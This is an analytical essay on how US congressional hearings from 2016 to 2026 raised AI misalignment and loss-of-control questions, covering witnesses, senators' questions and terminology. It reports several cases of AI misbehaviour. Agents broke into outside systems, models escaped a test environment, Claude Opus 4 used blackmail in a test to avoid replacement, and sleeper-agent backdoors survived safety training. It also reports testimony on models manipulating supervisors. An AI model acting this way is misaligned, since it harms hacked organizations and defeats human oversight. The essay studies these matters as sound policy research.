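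Some chief executives may warn about catastrophe partly as advertising, since the warnings make their product sound powerful, and one could defend Leach on that basis. But advertising is a poor explanation for Bengio's and Russell's warnings. As Leach notes, both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July both asked for rules that companies would have had to obey.

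The clearest sign of the witnesses' influence in the July record concerns AI's dangers, not its benefits. Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary" about AI, that the image of a machine out of control riveted them, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced these nightmares. Senators are polite to their guests, so his remarks may overstate the effect, but they suggest that the panel strengthened a concern he already had.

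A better test would compare what the same senators said before and after hearing from the industry, or compare them with senators who heard other witnesses. It would also have to separate the effect of hearings from that of the other ways companies reach Congress. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, linked Altman's friendly reception in 2023 to intimate events such as a private dinner. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that lobbying on AI had grown by 265 percent in three years. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, and the top 30 organizations were all corporations or corporate trade associations.

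Leach cites an older case with stronger evidence of a coordinated message. Ari Waldman studied more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings held between 2015 and 2020, and at every one, technology executives presented privacy as a matter of users controlling their own data. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance often followed the industry's own practices. The agency adopted something close to the executives' message, but this doesn't prove that their testimony caused the guidance.

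### Questions without a transcript

Legislators also question experts in private. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and announced "AI Insight Forums". Three other senators, two of them Republicans, hosted the forums with him. Nine sessions between September and December 2023 had 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023).

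The first forum was closed to the press and the public. VentureBeat reported that Schumer wanted the guests to talk to one another while senators and their staffs "just listen". More than 65 senators came to hear 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but the senators could not ask questions. Five senators had attended the hearing with Bengio and Russell two months earlier.

About 60 percent of the guests at the first Senate AI Insight Forum were prominent figures from technology companies, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Beforehand, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the companies would be able to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*.

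Later forums had a wider mix of guests. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Labor unions had sent 13 people by the seventh forum. Nurses, hotel workers and civil rights groups spoke at the forums, which the public could not hear. None of them had a witness at the six public hearings in Leach's study.

On December 6, the eighth forum took up "doomsday scenarios" with 17 guests. Besides the hosts, two senators attended at least part of it. Schumer began by asking each guest to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for general AI. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. That can include catastrophe from misuse, but the question comes close to asking about control of AI.

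Miller collected some of the answers afterwards. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gave a figure in the double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk in the range of other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, arguing that people are deciding what will happen, not forecasting the weather.

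Russell also said that several guests had put the probability at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. The public cannot check this without a transcript, and has only the written statements and whatever guests chose to tell reporters.

On September 16, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a private briefing for senators of both parties. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported the plan a week earlier. The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), they were to have one hour, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google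 or Meta was on the program.

A panel like this almost guarantees that loss of control comes up. But senators who doubt the danger hear no expert who shares their doubts, and nobody can answer for the companies. As he left, Hinton said there was perhaps one year left to set limits (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Tegmark told Fox News Digital that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Both accounts come from speakers, and neither includes the senators' questions.

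### Requests and refusals

Some questions go unasked because no hearing is held. On August 10, 2026, 19 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, asking for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) cited the OpenAI break-in, the threat to jobs, and three incidents in which Anthropic's models had left a test environment to hack another organization, which Anthropic had failed to notice for months. They wanted the executives to answer under oath and independent experts to testify.

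The signers could only ask for this, because the House rule that lets the minority call its own witnesses does not apply until the majority has scheduled a hearing. Ro Khanna of California, who had asked about mandatory testing at the June 2025 hearing, was among the signers.

Seven weeks later a Senate subcommittee held the "Rogue AI" hearing. Liu reported that Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said Altman had declined an invitation to appear. A committee can compel testimony by subpoena, but not by invitation. Altman had accepted invitations in May 2023 and May 2025.

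In Altman's absence, Chris Painter of the evaluation nonprofit METR described to senators what OpenAI's agents had done. No one from OpenAI was there to tell them what its managers had known, and when.

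## Questions about general AI before 2023

OpenAI sent a witness to the first congressional hearing on AI, in November 2016. *Statement of Greg Brockman* introduced it to the senators as a nonprofit research company chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and the first question about general AI at a hearing devoted to AI drew its wording from that remark and the *Terminator* films. Members asked about general AI a few more times in 2017 and 2018, and witnesses mostly told them that it was a long way off.

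### Cruz and Skynet

Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2016 hearing, began with economic growth, privacy and the danger of falling behind China and Russia. His opening statement, which his office published in full, refers once to "potential threats" and does not mention loss of control.

Cruz later asked about the dangers. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, quoted him as asking "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", a reference to the AI system in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, Cruz also asked whether Musk's worry about the demon was justified.

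Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, answered that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. But he also thought people should already be working on some basic questions, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, called existing systems "idiot savants" that could only search the space people had set for them. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* reported Moore's answer. It also reported that Greg Brockman said on November 30, 2016, that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to deal with questions people could answer now.

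The witnesses agreed that general AI posed no imminent threat but that the time to start thinking about one was now. This gave the senators little to act on. The panel mainly asked for more federal money for basic research, and it would have made the same request even if no one had worried about dangerous AI.

The written testimony was more specific. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the ways in which AI systems might take "costly, unintended actions", either because someone attacked them or because they met a situation their designers had not considered. It also mentioned the fear that smart systems might modify themselves, and treated this as a subject for research. Horvitz described several lines of work:

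- verification, which means proving that a system will stay within certain limits
- failsafe design, which engineers in other fields already use
- methods for coping with "unknown unknowns", the situations that never came up in the laboratory

Elsewhere in his testimony, Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, argued that the values guiding autonomous systems should be aligned with those of people and society. The idea of misalignment was therefore on the record from the first AI hearing. Yet in 2015 he had told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, a remark that Gizmodo's *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence* cited the day before the hearing.

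Brockman described a move from narrow AI systems, which do one thing extremely well, to general ones that would "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble". He wanted the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress, partly because advanced AI had seemed imminent for decades and the public needed a way to tell progress from hype. He also urged developers to think about safety early, because the builders of the internet had treated security as an afterthought and companies were still dealing with the consequences.

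Brockman and Horvitz cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper about the ways machine-learning systems can cause unintended harm. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who testified to the Senate seven years later as the head of Anthropic. Moore (2016), in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, wrote that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent advances, created the potential to go beyond narrow AI to general AI, but spent far more space on talent and funding.

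Witnesses raised general AI first, in the statements they filed before the hearing. Cruz may well have known this from staff, but his question used the words of Musk and Hollywood rather than those of the witnesses. None of the four press and trade accounts of the day mentions a senator asking about the safety research that Horvitz and Brockman had described. These accounts are short, though, and the full text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017).

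Most of the hearing was about other topics. John Thune of South Dakota, who chaired the full committee, asked how to win what Moore called the "talent war", and Moore said it began in middle school. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, also brought up Musk, but for a prediction about jobs. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* quoted Nelson as saying that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. The witnesses also discussed who is liable when an intelligent machine makes a mistake, how bias gets into data, and how to pay for AI in space exploration. Brockman said the biggest risk was losing the openness of AI research.

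The Joint Economic Committee had already held a hearing on automation and jobs in May 2016, six months before the hearing that Cruz called the first on AI (*The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*, 2016). Cruz was also a member of the Joint Economic Committee.

### The same question a year later

On December 12, 2017, another subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee met to discuss AI in the economy. Its chairman, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, listed data privacy, cybersecurity, the workforce, and "human control and oversight" among the issues to address, but nobody followed up on the last of these.

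Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was the first to mention general AI. In an opening statement, Felten said there had been much less progress on a single all-purpose artificial brain, "like we see in the movies", than on narrow AI. In the written version, Felten argued that there was no clear technical path to general AI, so policy should concentrate on narrow AI "for at least the next decade". That decade runs until the end of 2027, but senators were hearing testimony about loss of control less than six years into it.

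Felten also told the senators that AI systems would eventually devise complex strategies of their own, while people would "continue to decide which goals the system should pursue". Misalignment occurs when people fail to determine a system's goals. No senator asked how people would make sure that a system pursued the goals they had chosen.

Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, used the last of his four questions to ask whether general AI was science fiction, "like more of a James Bond movie than where we are today". Felten agreed that it was science fiction for now and said that lawmakers should stay alert to the possibility, "but it's not close". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, later asked which claims about AI and jobs seemed alarmist. Dario Gil of IBM named the ones that assumed general AI, which he said was "decades away at best".

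Cruz then asked about Skynet again. This time he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI might redesign itself ever faster until it superseded people, and then Musk's remark about the demon. "How concerned should we be about the prospect of general AI?" he asked, and then, referring again to the *Terminator* films, he asked when Skynet would go online. The wording is so close to the 2016 version that it was probably a prepared line. Route Fifty's quotation from 2016 has "the general prospects of AI", which may be a reporter's slip. Cruz mentioned the earlier hearing in the same turn, but not the answers Horvitz, Moore or Brockman had given there.

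The room laughed. Felten said, "Hopefully never", and Cruz replied, "That's the right answer."

Felten then said that virtually everyone in the field agreed that such scenarios were far in the future, and that the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most skeptical of them. He added that current risks were "baby versions" of those general AI would bring, so policies that already made sense would also help prepare for it.

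The argument about baby versions of the risks is the most interesting, and it depends on those risks developing gradually. Felten had proposed in writing that developers state which safety properties a system is designed to have and back this with evidence. That would work as well for general AI as for a program that scores loans. But a rule about representative data would help little with a system that resisted correction.

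Gil agreed with Felten. Gil said practitioners would all put general AI 20 or more years away, which among scientists was a "code word for saying we just don't know". Gil added that nobody was anywhere near building it and that it would be a mistake to base policy on a long-term hypothetical. The admission of uncertainty undercut this conclusion, because not knowing when general AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is decades away, which is what Gil had told Young. Cruz thanked Gil, and the next senator asked about training workers.

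No one seems to have followed up on it in writing either. The record lists written questions from four senators, and neither Cruz nor Moran is among them.

The printed record shows what each of the eleven senators who asked questions was interested in:

| Senator | Subjects, in the order asked |
|---|---|
| Wicker (R) | Industries that stand to gain; regulation; in a second turn, research money, police robots, other countries' mistakes and automated cyberattacks |
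| Schatz (D) | Lack of diversity in the industry; bias in policing; in a second turn, autonomous weapons |
| Moran (R) | Research funding; education; farming; whether general AI is science fiction |
| Peters (D) | Market concentration; wages and inequality |
| Udall (D) | Bots that buy up popular toys; privacy |
| Young (R) | Preparing workers; alarmist claims about jobs |
| Cantwell (D) | Cybersecurity; the government's own use of AI |
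| Markey (D) | Net neutrality; children's privacy; AI in toys |
| Cruz (R) | Barriers to AI's growth; general AI and Skynet |
| Cortez Masto (D) | The skills gap |
| Blumenthal (D) | Self-driving cars |

Under the rule applied above to the June 2025 House hearing, only Cruz asked a control question, and it counts because of the Hawking quotation before it. Moran asked whether general AI was realistic, which does not count as a control question. Cruz's question and the answers take up less than one of the about 25 printed pages of questioning. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate's 2023 hearing with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked only about cars.

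Wicker asked whether a hostile force could empower AI to decide on a cyberattack "without a human being at that end", and how close that was to reality. Gil said it was possible. Felten compared it to a computer virus, which already spreads by itself. Victoria Espinel of the software trade group BSA thought the person who set up the system would still have made the decision. The question doesn't quite count, because Wicker assumed that somebody hostile wanted the attack. Nobody asked whether an AI system might break into a network when no one wanted it to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

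### The House hearings of 2018

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led "Game Changers", a series of three House hearings on AI, between February and April 2018. At the last hearing, Kelly said that the first two had shown how much AI depends on collecting data, and that this raised concerns about privacy.

The House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) records that last hearing, which was about the roles of government and industry. Neither Hurd nor Kelly mentioned general AI. Hurd opened with AI's benefits, then discussed fake videos, cyberattacks, competition with other countries, bias, privacy and the future of work. Kelly discussed job losses, the misuse of Facebook users' data by the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, and the theft of data on more than 140 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax.

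Kelly also cited an Oxford study's estimate that automation put about 47 percent of US jobs at risk. Four months earlier, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had told senators that the estimate's method was flawed and that the study listed fashion models and barbers among the jobs to be automated. Kelly didn't mention the criticism. If witnesses' answers about jobs, the subject members asked about most, didn't carry over from one chamber to the other, it is not surprising that Felten's and Gil's answers about Skynet didn't either.

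Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a witness for Anthropic, came closest to the subject of control. Clark told the subcommittee under oath that existing regulatory tools were insufficient because AI was developing too quickly. As a remedy, Clark proposed norms, meaning a shared international sense of what it is right and wrong to do with the technology. These could cover safety research and having researchers examine the downsides of what they build. Clark then asked the members, "what are you concerned about"?

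Clark based the warning on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that he and colleagues had recently written. In an opening statement, Kelly had already quoted it on cyberattacks that would be harder to trace and more finely targeted. In 2016, by contrast, two witnesses cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but no account of the hearing mentions a senator taking it up. A report about misuse by hackers was easier for a member to use than a paper about machines that misunderstand their instructions, particularly in the year after the Equifax breach.

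Six members attended at least part of the hearing, including Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, who seven years later questioned a witness about a model that let a fictional person die.

Hurd said that the subcommittee's work would continue after the series, and he promised a summary of what it had learned, with recommended steps, in the coming weeks. In September 2018 he and Kelly published a white paper called *Rise of the Machines*. It grouped the challenges of AI under workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use, and had no heading for loss of control.

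Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held their joint hearing on June 26, between the series and the white paper. Before any witness spoke, Representative Barbara Comstock raised general AI in her opening statement, asking whether people might one day lose control of machines they had created, a question that would also fit a hearing in 2026.

Brockman returned to Congress for OpenAI and warned the House Science Committee against being caught unaware by general AI. In 2016 he had said it could take up to a century and had preferred to discuss nearer problems. Tim Persons of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, doubted that the technology was moving so fast. The third witness, Fei-Fei Li, represented AI4ALL, a group that Felten had praised to senators for its work on the field's lack of diversity.

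The June House hearing was more useful on general AI than the two Senate hearings because Brockman, whose company was trying to build it, and an official with no stake in it disagreed about how soon it might arrive. Cruz's panels had agreed that the danger was remote, so senators had no reason to press them. The disagreement in the House also weakens Felten's claim that the people closest to the research worried least, although Brockman was only one of those people, and developers have reasons to make their goal seem near.

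### From 2019 to 2022

Congress continued to hold hearings on AI after 2018, but their titles suggest a focus on other dangers. In June 2019 Clark testified at one House hearing on deepfakes and at another called "Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications". A House Science subcommittee held one called "Trustworthy AI: Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence" in September 2022. Titles are weak evidence of what legislators asked, though, since the hearing called "Digital Decision-Making" included a question about Skynet.

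Indirect evidence suggests that members rarely asked about control of AI in these four years. The AI Index's count of witnesses was still low in 2022, so there were few people to ask, and the earlier rise in members' interest that Transformer described came only in the spring of 2023. No one has published a search of these years for such questions, so we can't say that members asked none.

CoCoHD has transcripts from these years, so a proper check is possible, but the search terms are hard to choose. In the questioning of December 2017, nobody used the words "superintelligence", "misalignment" or "loss of control". A search based on the vocabulary of 2023 would therefore have found nothing there, although a senator asked whether machines might supersede humanity. Searches for "general AI", "Skynet" or "Hawking" would have found Cruz's question, and a search for "science fiction" would have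 found Moran's.

A search of the later years should include those older terms, along with "Terminator", "Musk" and "existential risk", a phrase that Felten used in answering Cruz. Someone would then have to read each result in context, since senators cite Musk for many reasons, as Nelson did in 2016. The dataset also lacks the 2021 and 2022 hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation, so the search would miss any questions asked there.

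## Who brought misalignment and loss of control into hearings

Witnesses brought most of the technical vocabulary of AI risk into hearings, much of it between May and July 2023. In May Sam Altman told senators that safety standards should include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. On June 22 Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked the House Science Committee to fund methods for evaluating AI systems before release. According to Hendrix's transcript, he also wanted research on designing agents that "will persistently follow a set of values in all situations". He was describing alignment, the opposite of misalignment, without using the word. In July Yoshua Bengio used it and defined it for a Senate subcommittee.

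Members sometimes raised these ideas before the witnesses did. At the June hearing Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, mentioned "existential risks" before Matheny spoke. The table below lists the earliest known mention of seven ideas in a hearing, though unsearched transcripts may contain earlier ones. Deception counts only if the AI system itself deceives, which excludes Amy Klobuchar's question about scammers who fake a granddaughter's voice. A member's mention is "unprompted" if no witness had already raised the idea aloud at that hearing.

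| Idea | Earliest use found | Speaker | Role | Did a member later use it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nov. 30, 2016, in writing | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Witness | Yes: Raja Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 |
| Loss of control | June 26, 2018 | Barbara Comstock (R) | Member | Yes: Richard Blumenthal, July 2023; Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 |
| Superintelligence | Sept. 17, 2024, as "super intelligent AI" | David Evan Harris, formerly Meta | Witness | No: Ritchie Torres and Jill Tokuda used it in June 2025, after a witness had |
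| Deception | Sept. 17, 2024 | Blumenthal (D) | Member | None found |
| Self-replication | May 16, 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Witness | Yes: Blumenthal, July 2023 |
| Automated AI research | June 25, 2025 | Nathaniel Moran (R) | Member | None found |
| Evaluations | May 16, 2023 | Altman | Witness | Yes: Blumenthal, July 2023, as "testing and auditing" |

The table tracks terms, so it makes some ideas look newer than they are. For example, in 2017 Ted Cruz described automated AI research without using that term when he quoted Stephen Hawking on AI that redesigns itself.

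A member who speaks first in a hearing may still have got an idea from a witness. Before anyone testified at the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal described a machine that was "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" and another "programmed to resist any turning off". He had read the witnesses' written testimony, so he may have taken these phrases or ideas from it.

Private conversations are harder to trace. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi asked Jack Clark of Anthropic whether its model, Claude, could work out what someone had left out of a diary. He knew to ask because Clark had told members at an earlier meeting about trying this after the birth of a child. In July 2023 Blumenthal referred to a conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about how the company tested its model for biological dangers. We know about these two only because the members mentioned them.

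### What three witnesses told senators in July 2023

Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell all discussed control at the July 25 hearing, but each of them sorted the risks differently.

Amodei sorted AI risks by how soon he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were short-term risks. Misuse of systems good at science and engineering was a medium-term risk, and he thought biological misuse was likely in two to three years. In the long term, he said, models might "threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous". When Blumenthal later asked about the long-term risk, Amodei said that truly autonomous models were more than two or three years away, but might not be "a whole lot more than that".

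Amodei's remedy for all three was to require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government experts. He thought this was sensible for any powerful machine. He admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, because developers can't easily find everything a system might do wrong until many people are using it. He said that without a way to measure risk, regulation would be a rubber stamp. Near the end of the hearing, he listed "autonomous replication" as one thing to test for.

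Bengio sorted the risks by what governments could do about them, and named four factors:

- access, meaning who can use powerful systems and under what rules
- alignment, or "ensuring that AI systems will act as intended", in agreement with people's values and norms
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data
- scope of action, meaning the harm a system can do through people or directly, for example over the internet

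This scheme is useful because it treats misalignment as one factor among several. A badly aligned system does less damage if it isn't very capable or isn't connected to the internet, so a government that can't solve alignment can still reduce the danger in other ways. The scheme also covers misuse, which a government can limit by restricting access.

Bengio also asked for research on defenses against "rogue AIs", since no regulation would be perfect. He wanted several secure laboratories in different countries to do this work, partly because one of the governments involved might stop being democratic. He said the organizations should be nonprofit. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not show how he calculated this.

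Russell had spent most of the previous decade on what he called the problem of control, meaning how people can permanently keep power over machines that surpass them. He raised the same question in his written testimony, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), about entities that "will eventually become" more powerful than people.

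Russell said the core problem was that people give AI systems fixed objectives and get the objectives wrong. He called it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarizing societies. Language models raised a further difficulty, he said, because nobody knows what their objectives are. He said they learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

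Russell proposed a kill switch that someone must use if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. (In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other computers.) He also wanted regulators to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, which would give companies a strong reason to understand their systems, because a recall could put them out of business. In the long run he wanted mathematical guarantees of safety, and computers that run only programs they can prove safe. He compared this with nuclear power, where, as he recalled, designers once had to show that a major accident would happen at most once in 10,000 years, and now at most once in 10 million.

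### What the senators picked up

Blumenthal took up more of this testimony than any other senator. He repeated Russell's joke about aliens who email humanity and get an out-of-office reply. He asked Bengio about the decentralized laboratories, and he asked the witnesses about Russell's proposal for recalls as a matter of consumer protection. He said that he and Josh Hawley, both former state attorneys general, had seen consumers ignore recalls, so AI would need "a cop on the beat".

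Blumenthal turned a warning about misuse into one about loss of control. Amodei had warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. Blumenthal said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", decide on its own that Joe Biden shouldn't be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He then asked whether defenses against such systems were within human reach, after saying that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was not decades away. Bengio corrected him, saying that it could take a few years but also "a couple of decades".

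Blumenthal next asked about control. He noted that Anthropic's published model card, which summarized how the company had tested its model, covered the risk of self-replication, and that OpenAI had run similar tests. He asked whether Congress should require companies to be able to shut down their systems. He used Microsoft's term for this, "safety brakes". Finally, he asked about AutoGPT, a program that uses a chatbot to take actions on the internet. Amodei said that such programs were not very effective yet but might be "a taste of the future".

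Four senators asked questions that afternoon. Blumenthal asked these three, the only ones that count as control questions under the coding rule applied to the June 2025 House hearing.

He did not use the word "alignment" in Bengio's sense. He used "align" once, to say that the White House's principles matched what members of Congress had been saying. Hawley imagined Anthropic's technology "aligned and integrated and folded into" Google's search engine.

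Hawley talked about control more than anyone, but he meant corporate ownership. His first question was about "who controls this technology currently", and he then turned to Google's stake in Anthropic, which he put at $300 million and at least 10 percent, and Microsoft's reported stake of almost half of OpenAI. He called a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare". He also asked Amodei whether Anthropic told its model not to help massive companies make a profit. In a sense, this is a question about whose values a model should follow. Bengio's definition of alignment refers to "our values" and leaves that question open.

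Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. The question was not about control, but two witnesses returned to the subject in their answers. Russell asked for systems that are "well understood, predictable, controllable", and Amodei mentioned autonomous replication.

Control also came up in a discussion of open models, which anyone can download. Amodei said that a company running its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change the model. Once the company releases the model for download, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands." None of the senators pointed out that this is a problem for Russell's recall proposal, since nobody can recall a copy that has already been downloaded.

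The other senators had different worries. Klobuchar asked about election fakes, scams and researchers' access to social media data. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians. Blackburn said that when the country singer Martina McBride tried to build a playlist on Spotify, McBride had to refresh it 13 times before a song by a woman came up.

The day after the hearing, Blumenthal's office published a summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. It puts his warning about what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it" directly under the title. The text begins with election security, as his questions did at the hearing, but a reader who stopped there might take "control" to be mostly about elections.

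### Former insiders in September 2024

The same subcommittee held "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" on September 17, 2024. By then Blumenthal was raising misalignment before the witnesses did. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said in his opening statement that AI as smart as people would be capable of "deceiving us, manipulating us, and concealing facts from us". He had again read the written testimony, and he quoted it during the hearing.

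William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI on what became its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He told senators that people train current systems by rewarding them "when they appear to be doing the right thing", and that this would not be enough for systems that can find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide their misbehavior until they are released.

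A system can earn the reward by behaving well or by only appearing to, and the supervisor can't always tell which. Russell had described a different problem, in which social media companies got what they asked for but had asked for the wrong thing. Here, people may want the right thing and still reward the wrong behavior because they can't see it. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other, and no senator asked about either.

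OpenAI had assigned the superalignment team to find better methods. Saunders said its members had to work things out as they went along, "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible". The team no longer existed by the time he testified. He said its leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He had left in February 2024.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said that people outside the industry often treated general AI as science fiction or marketing, while companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seriously trying to build it. She said many people inside these companies thought they might succeed in 10 or 20 years, or even in one to three, and many of the same people believed that the result could be "literal human extinction". AI companies often argued that the science was too young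 for regulation. In Toner's view, this amounted to admitting that they had no good way of telling when their systems would become smarter than people, or of making sure that those systems would not do massive harm.

The other two witnesses had worked on different problems. Harris, formerly of Meta, had worked on elections and bias. He said that Russell had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and that as a sociologist he found it hard to decide what he thought. But he found almost no disagreement on policy, since both groups wanted licensing, liability and ways to trace AI-generated content. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, was more skeptical. She said she didn't know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and thought it might be better to build models for specific tasks, which people could test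 and control more easily.

Six senators besides Blumenthal spoke. Alex Padilla of California asked about an agreement by OpenAI and Anthropic to share models with the government's AI Safety Institute for testing. Dick Durbin of Illinois asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate the industry. Hawley asked Toner about OpenAI's safety procedures, and John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what licensing would accomplish.

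Blackburn came closest to asking about the behavior of AI systems themselves. She asked whether intelligence (the ability to think) and agency (the ability to act) were different concepts that carried different threats. Toner said they were distinct but closely related, since companies could turn a chatbot into an agent with a little extra software. She said the ultimate goal might be a system that someone gives about $100,000 and that comes back later with a million. Blackburn's question does not count as a control question, because an agent that acts without people may still be doing what they want.

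Just before Blackburn's turn, Blumenthal read out a post by Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team and then moved to Anthropic. Leike had written that OpenAI should spend much more effort on security, monitoring, safety and superalignment, among other things, and Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they agreed. No other senator's question that day is one a coder might count as a control question. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, named three problems in reply, which were keeping dangerous models from being stolen, stopping users from getting around their safeguards, and supervising models that might be smarter than their supervisors. Mitchell agreed with Leike, but she took his post to mean that companies leave their safety staff out of important decisions.

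Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers. Saunders said that when he resigned, departing OpenAI employees would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company or tell anyone they had signed. Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws often protect only reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Agreements like OpenAI's could keep the people who know most about a company's safety work from testifying, or make them more careful about what they say when they do.

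Witnesses talked about control at length in September 2024, but senators asked at most one question about it. The senators may have thought they could do more about the companies than about the technology. A senator can draft a law to protect whistleblowers, but it is much less clear what Congress should do about a system that learns to please its supervisors.

### Members cite experiments in 2025

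By the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members could point to something an AI system had done in a test. Two results from Anthropic came up.

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it. It sometimes threatened to reveal the executive's affair. In the "sleeper agents" study, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then, for example, to write insecure code. They found that the usual safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

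Clark described the blackmail test in his opening statement. He said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had seen this behavior in the real world. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, also described the test, but he credited one of Clark's recent newsletters (Clark writes a weekly one called *Import AI*). Dunn was unsure of the details and named both ChatGPT and Claude as the model. He also asked about a "sleeper mode" in Chinese AI before Clark had mentioned the sleeper study. He cited no source, so he may not have known about the research.

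Krishnamoorthi used a week-old result from the test in which a model let a fictional person die. His staff had also run their own small test, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They asked Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote one.

Blumenthal had cited a company's testing two years earlier, but he mentioned only that the testers had looked for self-replication, not what they found. In 2025 members cited results. This probably made the subject easier to raise, since a member no longer had to speculate about the future or rely on films. (Krishnamoorthi still showed a clip from *The Matrix*.)

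However, the evidence came from a narrow source, since Anthropic ran the tests and one of its founders both wrote the newsletter and testified. Members could question someone who knew the work well, but nobody from another AI company was there to confirm or dispute what he said. Companies that publish fewer of their bad results give Congress less to ask about and might therefore look safer.

### Mark Beall and superintelligence

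Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, introduced the word "superintelligence" at the June 2025 hearing. He told members that the United States was in two races with China. He said people understood the first, which was for commercial, military and political advantage. The second was toward artificial superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems.

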